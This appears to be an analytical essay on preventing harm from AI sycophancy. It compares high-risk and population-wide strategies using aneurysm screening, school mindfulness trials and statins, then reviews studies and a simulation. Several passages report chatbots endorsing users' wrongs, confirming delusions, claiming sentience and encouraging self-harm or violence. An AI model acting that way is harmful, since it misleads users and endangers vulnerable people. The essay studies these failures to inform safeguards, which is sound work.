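An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery. It usually causes no symptoms until it bursts, and then it is often fatal. Surgeons can repair it beforehand, but the repair is a major operation, so they need to know who has a dangerous one.

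The Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study (MASS) randomly divided about 67,800 British men aged 65 to 74 into two groups and invited one group for an ultrasound scan. *Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm* (2004) reports that 27,147 men accepted, about 80% of those invited, and that the scans found 1,333 aneurysms, most of them small. *Using predictions from a joint model for longitudinal and survival data* explains that doctors rescanned aneurysms of 3.0 to 4.4 cm every year and those of 4.5 to 5.4 cm every three months, and considered surgery only at 5.5 cm. Only 166 men, or 0.6% of those scanned, had an aneurysm that large at the first scan.

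In the early results, 65 men in the group invited to screening had died of an aneurysm, compared with 113 in the control group. *Final follow-up of the Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study (MASS) randomized trial* (Thompson, Ashton and colleagues, 2012) reports totals of 224 and 381 after 13 years, a 42% reduction (95% confidence interval 31% to 51%). That is about one death avoided for every 216 men invited.

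MASS narrowed the search in two steps, first by age and sex, which a health service already has on file, and then with a quick, painless scan that gives a measurement in centimetres. Because most aneurysms grow slowly, doctors could keep watching the doubtful cases instead of deciding at once. The men in MASS also had to do much less than the people in Inter99, since they only had to attend a scan and, in a few cases, have an operation.

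The benefit of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms depends on how common they are, which depends largely on smoking. *Screening Older Adult Men for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* reports that later programmes found aneurysms in 1.5% to 7.1% of men, and that at most 7% of those aneurysms were large. Screening saves fewer lives per thousand men where fewer of them have dangerous aneurysms, so a successful population-wide campaign against smoking weakens the case for it. The two strategies could interact in the same way for AI assistants. If a less sycophantic default made delusional spirals rarer, a larger share of a detector's alerts would be false.

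A company could copy the first step by using something it already knows, such as conversation length, to decide which conversations to examine more closely. The second step would be much harder to copy, because nothing in a transcript is as easy to measure as the width of an artery, and a spiral may develop too quickly for the company to wait and check again.

### Mental health lessons and workshops in schools

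A psychological safeguard that every user receives is more like a course of mental health lessons for every pupil than a physical remedy for aneurysms or smallpox. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, tested such a course in the MYRIAD trial, with 8,376 pupils, aged about 12 on average, in 84 British secondary schools. In 43 randomly chosen schools, teachers gave ten lessons in mindfulness, which means paying attention to one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings with curiosity and kindness. The other 41 schools continued their usual social and emotional teaching.

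A year later, the mindfulness pupils were no better off in risk of depression, behaviour and social functioning, or well-being. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The three effect sizes in MYRIAD were 0.005, 0.02 and 0.02, and the confidence intervals ruled out anything larger than 0.07 in either direction. Poor delivery probably doesn't explain these results, because teachers taught the course competently and the average pupil attended nine of the ten lessons. But pupils rated the lessons 4.7 out of 10 on average, and few practised at home.

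Pupils who were already struggling may have done worse with the lessons than without them. In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (2022), Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues sorted the pupils into low-risk and high-risk groups, mainly to see whether the lessons affected them differently. After a year, high-risk pupils who had taken the lessons scored 1.47 points worse on a 60-point depression scale than high-risk pupils who hadn't, and slightly worse on well-being. The researchers considered these differences too small to matter clinically, but they advised against giving the course to everyone. They suggested that brief lessons may draw a pupil's attention to upsetting thoughts without offering enough help dealing with them.

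This harm may not have been real. In *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, Bonell, Rose‐Clarke and colleagues (2026), including Kuyken, who led MYRIAD, count nine statistically significant results among the trial's 104 tests, when chance alone would produce about five. However, chance should produce favourable results as often as unfavourable ones, and all five secondary outcomes that differed between the groups in the main analysis were worse in the group given mindfulness lessons. Those outcomes overlap, though. An anxious pupil will score badly on several of them, so a single chance difference between the groups could show up in all five.

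Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*. They found that the small negative effects had disappeared after two years and that pupils still gained little overall. But because of the pandemic they could follow up only 42% of pupils in the larger of the trial's two cohorts, and they did not analyse the high-risk pupils separately. The course's lack of benefit is therefore well established, while harm to vulnerable pupils remains a possibility. Bonell and colleagues describe two other English trials in which pupils given lessons meant to raise awareness of mental health had more emotional difficulties a year later.

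#### Does Rose's argument apply to these lessons?

Bonell and colleagues use Rose's argument to defend universal programmes. They point out that improving every pupil's score by 0.1 standard deviations would noticeably reduce the number with severe problems. If scores follow a bell curve and a severe problem means being more than two standard deviations worse than average, this would cut the share of pupils with severe problems by about a fifth, from about 2.3% to 1.8%, even though hardly any pupil would notice the change.

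Andrews and Foulkes (2026), in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, reply that Rose's argument holds only if the benefit is reliable enough to be worth spreading. In the review that both sides cite, the long-term effects of universal programmes were 0.07 for depression and 0.09 for anxiety, with confidence intervals that included zero. The calculation also assumes that everybody's score moves by the same amount, which the MYRIAD subgroup results call into question. If the pupils with the worst scores gain nothing or get worse, the average can improve without any fall in severe cases.

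Andrews and Foulkes would rather spend the time and money on pupils who want or need help. Reviews report larger effects from targeted programmes than from universal ones. Gee, Reynolds and colleagues (2020) pooled 45 trials of programmes for young people who already had symptoms in *Effectiveness of indicated school-based interventions for adolescent depression and anxiety*. Immediately after the programmes, the effects were 0.34 for depression and 0.49 for anxiety, according to the summary in *Early interventions in mental health services*. Hayes, Deniz and colleagues (2025) found effects of 0.11 and 0.09 for universal programmes in *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people*.

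This gap is weaker evidence for targeting than it looks. Pupils with symptoms have more room to improve, and a programme for them reaches fewer people. If one pupil in five has symptoms, an effect of 0.34 on those pupils raises the average for the whole school by about 0.07, which is less than the 0.11 from a universal programme. The gains Gee and colleagues found also faded, with no lasting effect on anxiety and none on depression beyond six months. A meta-analysis cited in *The Cool Kids as a School-Based Universal Prevention and Early Intervention Program* found almost the same effect on anxiety from universal programmes (0.19) as from targeted ones (0.22). The case for targeting depends on whether the universal benefit is real, and on how much more it matters to help a depressed pupil than one who is well.

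#### Letting pupils choose

A British trial called BESST let pupils volunteer for help instead of screening them. At a school assembly, researchers told older pupils about a one-day workshop on stress and invited them to sign up. Trained therapists taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy at the workshop and phoned the pupils afterwards. Of the 900 pupils aged 16 to 18 who joined the trial, 314 had high depression scores. Lisk, James and colleagues (2024), in *Brief Educational Workshops in Secondary Schools Trial (BESST)*, report that about 70% of these had never asked their family doctor for help with their mental health.

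Six months later, high-scoring pupils who had been offered the workshop were less depressed than similar pupils in the comparison schools, with an effect size of 0.52. In *Do all adolescents benefit equally from school-based mental health interventions?*, Duagi, Carter and colleagues (2026) followed these pupils for longer. They estimated that 20% of the workshop group had returned to the normal range after a year, against 7% of the comparison group. At 18 months the figures were 16% and 9%, though by then more than a quarter of the trial's participants had dropped out. Pupils who began with milder symptoms saw no benefit for depression.

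The workshop cost about £110 per pupil, and the MYRIAD mindfulness lessons about £71. Giving the lessons to a whole year group of 200 would cost as much as 128 workshop places, which is probably more than pupils would want.

A similar invitation might reach AI users who know they have a problem, such as people who feel they depend too much on a companion chatbot. It would probably miss those in a delusional spiral, who think they have made a discovery and see no reason to sign up for help.

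MYRIAD is a reason for caution about population-wide safeguards that add something to everyone's conversations, such as reminders about mental health or prompts to reflect on one's feelings. A less sycophantic default is different because it takes something away, as the salt programme did. Rose did not presume that additions like these were safe. A developer testing one should report the results for vulnerable users separately, because an average effect of zero could hide harm to them.

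### Drugs for heart disease

In the model by Manuel and colleagues, giving statins to Canadians at high overall risk averted about seven times as many deaths as lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2%. This is partly because of how statins work. They cut cardiovascular disease by about a fifth for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol, whatever the patient's age, sex or starting risk, according to *Lifetime effects and cost-effectiveness of standard and higher-intensity statin therapy*.

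A drug that lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion prevents more disease when it is given to people at high risk. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years and another has a 1% chance. A statin that lowers each risk by a fifth brings the first down to 16% and the second to 0.8%. Doctors would have to treat 25 people like the first to prevent one heart attack or stroke, but 500 people like the second. The pill costs the same for both, so ranking patients by risk more accurately lets doctors prevent more disease for the same money.

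*Population Impact & Efficiency of Benefit‐Targeted Versus Risk‐Targeted Statin Prescribing* includes the extreme, hypothetical case of a perfect predictor, which sorts people into those certain to fall ill and those certain to stay well. There would then be no reason to treat the second group. Rose's case for population-wide prevention depends partly on how much less accurate real predictions are.

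A high-risk measure needs a good remedy as well as good prediction. The American trial MRFIT enrolled 12,866 men at high risk of heart disease and offered an intensive programme of blood pressure drugs, help to stop smoking, and dietary advice. The researchers had found the right men but could not lower their risk enough. *Evaluating and rethinking public health for the 21st century* cites the trial as an emblematic example of the limited impact of focusing on individuals.

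The historical evidence also favours population measures more than Manuel's model does. In England and Wales, 68,230 fewer people died of coronary heart disease in 2000 than would have died at the 1981 death rate. *The imperative for health promotion in universal health coverage* attributes about 45,370 of these avoided deaths to lower smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure, and 81% of those were among people with no recognised heart disease. As with Ahmadi and Lanphear's estimate, family doctors may have helped prevent some of these deaths. Few healthy people were taking statins in 2000, so the figures provide little evidence of what the drugs could achieve now.

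Dutch experience suggests that medical care has become more important relative to public health measures over time. *Rise and fall of diseases in The Netherlands* says that public health measures, including road safety and taxes on tobacco and alcohol, were crucial to the rise in life expectancy up to the end of the twentieth century. It now gives part of the credit to medical care, which became more effective and which insurance made affordable. Even so, *Explaining the Decline in Coronary Heart Disease Mortality in the Netherlands* notes that many Dutch heart patients were not getting the preventive drugs recommended for them.

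For sycophancy, too, the better strategy may change as the tools improve. A company that cannot yet identify users at risk, or has nothing useful to offer them, has good reason to work first on the assistant's default behavior. It could reasonably shift its focus to those users if it later developed an accurate detector and a response shown to help.

### Conditions that favour a high-risk strategy

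In the successful programmes, the risk was concentrated in a fairly small group, and health workers had a cheap, accurate way to find that group and an effective remedy.

| Programme | Who was at high risk | How they were found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox containment | People close to a patient | The patient's visible rash | Vaccination |
| Aneurysm screening | Older men with a widened aorta | Ultrasound | Monitoring, then surgery |
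| BESST workshops | Older pupils with marked depressive symptoms | Pupils volunteered | A day of therapy-based training |
| Statins by overall risk | Adults with several risk factors | Routine measurements and questions | A daily pill |

These conditions multiply together. Suppose users at risk suffer 80% of the serious harm from sycophancy, a detector catches half of that harm in time, and the company's response prevents half of what the detector catches. The programme would then prevent 20% of all serious harm (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). A population-wide change that lowered everyone's risk by 20% would prevent just as much without identifying anybody. If any of the three numbers is close to zero, the programme will prevent little harm, however high the other two are. The early hepatitis B programme had an excellent vaccine but reached few of the people who needed it. In MRFIT, the remedy was too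 weak, even though it reached the right people.

The remedy also has to be tolerable for people who turn out not to need it. Vaccinating a smallpox patient's neighbour did little harm if the neighbour had not been exposed, so the teams could vaccinate more people than necessary. Aneurysm surgery is riskier, so surgeons waited until the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm before operating. Similarly, an AI company can tolerate many false alarms if a flag leads only to a franker reply, but it needs a much more accurate detector before it locks an account or contacts someone's family.

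## Is sycophancy harm spread across ordinary users or concentrated in a few?

The case for a high-risk strategy is strongest when most of the harm falls on a small group recognisable in advance. Severe harm from sycophancy appears to be rare, but rare harm can still be spread across ordinary users, so the choice of strategy depends on who is harmed as well as how many.

### Experiments with ordinary users

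Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average. People who were neither ill nor isolated could therefore get undeserved support just by asking about a quarrel.

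The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either took their side or didn't. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour.

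| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after a sycophantic reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. On a seven-point scale, sycophancy raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. A neutral tone did not make sycophantic replies less influential. Participants trusted replies labeled as AI-written less, but those replies influenced them just as much.

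People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Ordinary users are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by switching to franker assistants. Many of them are exposed, since Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

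#### Did some people react more than others?

The experiments also tested whether some kinds of people were more susceptible. Sycophancy was still the strongest predictor of people's answers after the researchers controlled for demographic traits, personality and attitudes to AI. But participants who saw the adviser as objective reacted more strongly in one experiment, and in another, those who felt positive about AI became more confident that they had been right. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible.

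The ratings alone can't show whether the harm is spread across users or concentrated in a few. An average fall of half a point could mean that every rating fell by half a point, or that one in ten fell by five points and the rest stayed the same. Comparing types of people would reveal the second pattern only if the researchers had measured the trait that set the affected people apart, and a personality questionnaire isn't designed to find people prone to delusions.

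The letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute are better evidence. About 75% of people who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Sampling error aside, the kind of reply must have made the difference for at least a quarter of participants, far more than a vulnerable 1% or 2%. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that the effect on social judgement is widespread.

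It is less clear how much harm the effect does. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than endorsement making them less so. The researchers also didn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Because they asked about intentions straight after one conversation, they couldn't tell whether the effect lasted or led anyone to lose a friend.

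### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often an assistant misleads people in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, sampled between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the roughly 110,000 that remained.

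The model rated conversations for "reality distortion potential", meaning their potential to leave the user with false beliefs, on a four-level scale from none to severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, while confirming a delusion or presenting invented information as fact would count as severe. The model also rated the risk that users would hand over their moral judgements to Claude and the risk that they would let it make important personal decisions for them.

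Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Mild cases were more than twenty times as common, at about 1 in 60, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. In moderate and severe cases, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. Typically, the user asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and the user built on the answer. In the worst cases, Claude told people that they were prophets, or that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

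#### How much of it involved vulnerable users?

The study also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. Moderate vulnerability meant acute distress or major disruption in the user's life, and severe vulnerability meant something like an immediate crisis or danger. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three dangers, and the more likely the user was to show signs of having acted on or come to believe it.

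This supports extra protection for vulnerable users, but it doesn't mean that they account for most of the potential harm, which also depends on how many conversations involve people who don't seem vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues found about 31,200 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, 2.1% of the total, and about 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Vulnerable users would account for half of those 7,200 if the potential appeared in about 12% of their conversations and 0.25% of the rest, a ratio of about 47 to 1. If it were ten times as common in vulnerable users' conversations, still a very strong association, they would account for about 18% of it.

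These ratios are illustrations rather than findings, but they show why a rate that rises with vulnerability isn't enough to justify protecting only vulnerable users. The association may also be partly circular, because the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the conversation's distortion from the same transcript. For example, a user's claim that spies are following them is a reason to rate the user as vulnerable and, if Claude agrees with the claim, to rate the conversation as distorting.

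Risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three dangers, compared with under 1% of those about software. An ordinary user therefore faces more risk when discussing a marriage than when debugging code, which is a reason to consider targeting by situation as well as by user.

#### Conversations are not people, and potential is not injury

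The study counted conversations without linking those from the same person, so its published rate is consistent with harm that is either fairly widespread or highly concentrated. Suppose everyone had 20 conversations in a week. If every severe case involved a different person, the 0.076% of conversations that were severe would affect 1.5% of users. If instead a few people had only severe conversations, 0.076% of users would be affected.

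The ratings also measure potential harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues separately checked conversations for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted inconsistently with their own values. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted.

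These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret taking an assistant's advice don't go back and say so in the same chat. People who have adopted a false belief may not know they have anything to regret. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with signs of an adopted false belief got more approval than average, while those with signs of a regretted action got less. A company that relied on complaints would therefore tend to miss the people whose beliefs had become most distorted.

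The ratings are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model matched human raters exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that severe cases are rare and that personal topics are riskier than technical ones, but not to treat 0.076% as a precise measurement. Users of other assistants may also differ from Claude's.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

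OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of three problems.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number, if there are 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
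| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column is based on the more than 800 million weekly users reported when OpenAI published its estimates. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. OpenAI warns that the problems are so rare that small changes in measurement could change the results considerably, and that a system sensitive enough to find them will flag some people by mistake.

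The estimates show how many people might need protection, but not how many ChatGPT has harmed. A service with hundreds of millions of users will have many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, however the chatbot behaves. Some will have been ill before they used it, and some will have received a helpful answer. Emotional attachment is different because the chatbot is part of the problem by definition, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of this attachment sycophancy causes.

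The estimates also miss people. Someone with a psychotic illness who asks only for recipes won't appear in the first row. A weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If they do, the group at risk is small and stable, and a company might learn who is in it. If most of them are new each week, far more people go through a dangerous period over a year, and anyone trying to protect them has less time to notice that they are at risk.

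OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% from Claude measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. OpenAI counted people based only on what they wrote, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations based partly on Claude's replies, whether or not the user was ill.

### Chat logs from 19 people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined severe cases using the chat histories of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. The participants came from an online survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists who had written about them. Their histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. With use this heavy, a small number of people could account for many of the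 worst conversations in a study like Anthropic's.

The researchers defined 28 categories of message and used a language model to apply them. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbot claimed or implied it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. In nine of the histories, the user had developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as one about travelling faster than light. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as a person in some way. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

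More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one marker of sycophancy, but one of the most common markers was summarising what the user had said, which a good therapist also does. Crediting the user or the user's ideas with grand significance is a clearer sign of sycophancy, and 37.5% of the messages did this. One chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes a multibillion-dollar product.

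The chatbots also handled crises unevenly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help within its next few messages in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in between a sixth and a third of cases (the paper gives both figures). An assistant that tends to go along with its user is especially dangerous when the user wants to hurt someone, though sycophancy isn't the only failing here.

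After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long as others. It is unclear from the logs whether affection from the chatbot keeps people talking or whether people who are already deeply involved are the ones who become romantic.

#### What self-selected cases cannot show

These are detailed accounts of real harm that a survey of a million conversations couldn't replace. But the participants chose to come forward, and the researchers excluded histories that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample doesn't represent chatbot users in general, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many people used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well.

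It also can't show how much sycophancy contributed to the delusions, because the logs of 19 equally heavy users without delusions might contain nearly as much flattery. This is the same problem as in Rose's twenty-cigarettes example.

The logs also do not show whether the harm fell mainly on people who were already vulnerable, because the researchers had no official diagnoses and only four participants gave even basic facts such as age or sex. People who join a support group or speak to a journalist may also differ from other victims, since they have usually realised that something went wrong and are well enough to describe it. Those who still believe in their discovery are less likely to volunteer.

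### Psychiatric records

Hospital records avoid some of these problems, because patients don't have to come forward as victims of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that a Danish team searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. According to PsyPost, two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 of these patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 cases.

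An American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients in mental health care. It found 73 patients whose use of AI was relevant and classified 28 of them as having what it called AI psychosis. Another 28 had psychotic symptoms with some AI-related content, and 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The patients with AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, and about two-thirds were male.

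The two studies give similar results for delusions. The Danish team found that delusions had worsened in about 0.02% of patients, and the American category covers 0.013%. Both figures are probably much too low, because a case is counted only if the patient mentioned a chatbot, the clinician recorded it, and the search found the note. The Danish team also found that such notes were becoming more common, which could reflect more harm, greater use of chatbots, or more clinicians asking about them.

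Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the Danish study, thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots seem to contribute significantly to strengthening grandiose or paranoid delusions. It is reasonable to warn patients about this, since a chatbot that agrees with a person's delusions may reinforce them. But neither study included people outside mental health care, so we can't tell from them how much more dangerous chatbots are for patients than for everyone else.

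The studies also show that a psychiatric diagnosis would define the at-risk group only loosely. Even if the true number of harmed patients in Denmark were a hundred times the 38 in the records, about 93% of the patients would not have been harmed. A safeguard for everyone with a psychiatric history would therefore mostly affect people who didn't need it. A mild one might still be worthwhile, but a severe restriction would be hard to justify.

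### People with no known psychiatric history

Some people seem to have developed delusions without any earlier mental illness. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) mentions press coverage of a 47-year-old man with no such history who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. It also discusses a clinical report by Pierre and colleagues, which it describes as the first published case of new psychosis associated with AI.

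Augustin and colleagues distinguish a chatbot that amplifies an existing illness from one that acts as a catalyst for new delusions in a previously healthy person. They suspect that the second process is less like schizophrenia than like the way people come to believe conspiracy theories or join cults. If so, it could begin with ordinary habits of mind, such as looking for evidence that confirms a favourite idea. If many previously healthy people develop delusions this way, a safeguard restricted to people with a diagnosis would miss them.

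But a person with no diagnosis may still have been at higher risk than most. Pierre and colleagues list risk factors including schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions that resemble a mild form of psychosis), lack of sleep, drug use and a family history of psychosis. Their patient also relapsed after stopping antipsychotic drugs and going back to the chatbot, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

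Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot supported. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause of the psychosis. A newspaper could report the same case as a chatbot causing psychosis in a healthy person, or as a drug-induced illness in which a chatbot happened to be involved.

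The published cases provide too little evidence to tell how often each description is right. Augustin and colleagues note that most include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, so an apparently new illness may be an old, undiagnosed one. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, add that reports may mix several conditions. In some cases, the chatbot may only supply the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway, while in others it may strengthen an exaggerated belief that never amounts to psychosis.

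Making assistants less sycophantic could prevent serious illness if chatbots turn passing suspicions into lasting convictions. But if chatbots mostly give a new theme to delusions that would have occurred anyway, it would change what people believe and prevent few illnesses. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to follow heavy users from before they became ill and compare those who had more and less sycophantic assistants.

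### Mild harms

The evidence suggests that sycophancy worsens social judgement among users generally, rather than mainly in a few. Cheng and colleagues produced this effect in ordinary adults with a single conversation, and they found no group that was clearly immune. The situation that triggers it is also common, since almost everybody quarrels with someone and many people now ask a chatbot about it. Protecting only the most susceptible users would therefore leave most of this harm in place.

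The main doubt is how much harm these small effects add up to. If people forget the chatbot's answer by the next day, many slightly worse judgements may do little damage. But if they return to the same assistant after every argument, as participants' preference for the flattering model suggests they might, the effects could build up enough to end a friendship or marriage. Repeated use could also concentrate the harm, because someone who consults an assistant about every disagreement would be harmed far more than someone who asks once a year.

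Dependence probably falls between mild and severe harm in how concentrated it is. Sycophancy made ordinary participants more willing to return to the AI, but OpenAI found signs of unusually strong attachment in only 0.15% of weekly users. The most dependent users were not always the most isolated. Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, while most came from people who had some support but felt it left gaps.

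### Severe harms

Delusional spirals and encouragement of suicide or violence affect a much smaller share of users. Existing illness, acute distress and very heavy use all seem to raise the risk, so a minority of users probably suffers much more than its share of the severe harm.

It is much less certain that a company could recognise this minority. The maker of a chatbot usually doesn't know which users have schizophrenia, as a psychiatrist would, and a user may not have a diagnosis to disclose. Family history and lost sleep are also poor guides on their own, because so many people who have them never become psychotic. Even if each trait raises the risk several times over, people without any obvious warning sign could still account for a substantial share of cases, as younger mothers did in Rose's figures on Down's syndrome.

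A user who is planning suicide or describes hearing voices needs a careful response now, even if such users turn out to be a minority of the people harmed. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a sycophantic assistant is safe for everyone else.

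## Would a small cut in sycophancy for everyone prevent much harm?

How much harm a cut in sycophancy would prevent depends on the dose-response curve, which shows how the probability of harm changes as sycophancy increases. Making an assistant 20% less sycophantic might prevent more or less than 20% of the harm. Sycophancy could be measured, for example, as the share of replies that tell users what they want to hear.

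### Three possible curves

If harm rises in a straight line with sycophancy, cuts of equal size prevent equal amounts of harm. A 20% cut in sycophancy would then prevent 20% of cases if none of them would have happened with a perfectly frank assistant, but only 10% if half would have happened anyway.

If sycophancy does harm only above a certain threshold, an assistant far above it could become noticeably franker without preventing any cases of harm. A small further improvement might then prevent nearly all of them.

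If each extra bit of sycophancy does more harm than the last, the first cuts prevent the most harm. For example, if harm is proportional to the square of sycophancy, a 20% cut leaves 64% of the harm (0.8 × 0.8) and prevents 36%.

Harm across a population can rise smoothly with sycophancy even if each person is harmed only above a certain threshold. Mild flattery would be enough to harm some people, while others would be harmed only by extreme flattery, so a small cut would protect those who were just above their own threshold.

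### A simulated user and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how different levels of sycophancy affect how many users become delusional, because it would be unethical to run that experiment on people. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is true in the simulation, but the user starts out undecided, giving it a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

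1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot replies. With a fixed probability, the reply is sycophantic and supports whatever the user just said, using invented evidence if necessary. Otherwise the chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
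4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The user in the basic version is naive and assumes every reply is honest. Evidence for safety is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous (60% against 40%), so each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. Once replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by 12, the user's odds are about 130 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous. The user is then just over 99% confident in a falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic delusional spiral.

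Each conversation ran for 100 rounds, and the probability of a sycophantic reply varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 conversations at each setting. A chatbot that was never sycophantic almost never caused a spiral. One that was always sycophantic caused a spiral in half the conversations, because its replies contained no information about vaccines and the user's early remarks determined which way the belief went. Even at a probability of 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than at 0.

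Invented evidence could mislead people even without flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every setting above zero. Sycophancy adds to the danger because the user's mistake shapes the chatbot's next piece of evidence, which strengthens the mistake.

#### The shape of the simulated curve

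The simulation's rules also imply a threshold above which this feedback takes over. If a user is almost certain that vaccines are dangerous, an honest chatbot would support that belief in 40% of its replies. If a tenth of replies are sycophantic, the figure rises to 46%, so the evidence still favours the truth and the user will tend to recover. Once more than about 17% of replies are sycophantic, most replies support the false belief, which can then sustain itself. At 50% sycophancy, 70% of replies support it.

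In the simulation, any amount of sycophancy raises the rate of spirals. The rate rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens towards the top. A rough calculation from the same rules gives a spiral rate below 1% with no sycophancy and about 30% when half the replies are sycophantic, which is well over half of the maximum rate. A modest cut would therefore prevent more spirals if sycophancy started in the middle of the range than if it started at the top.

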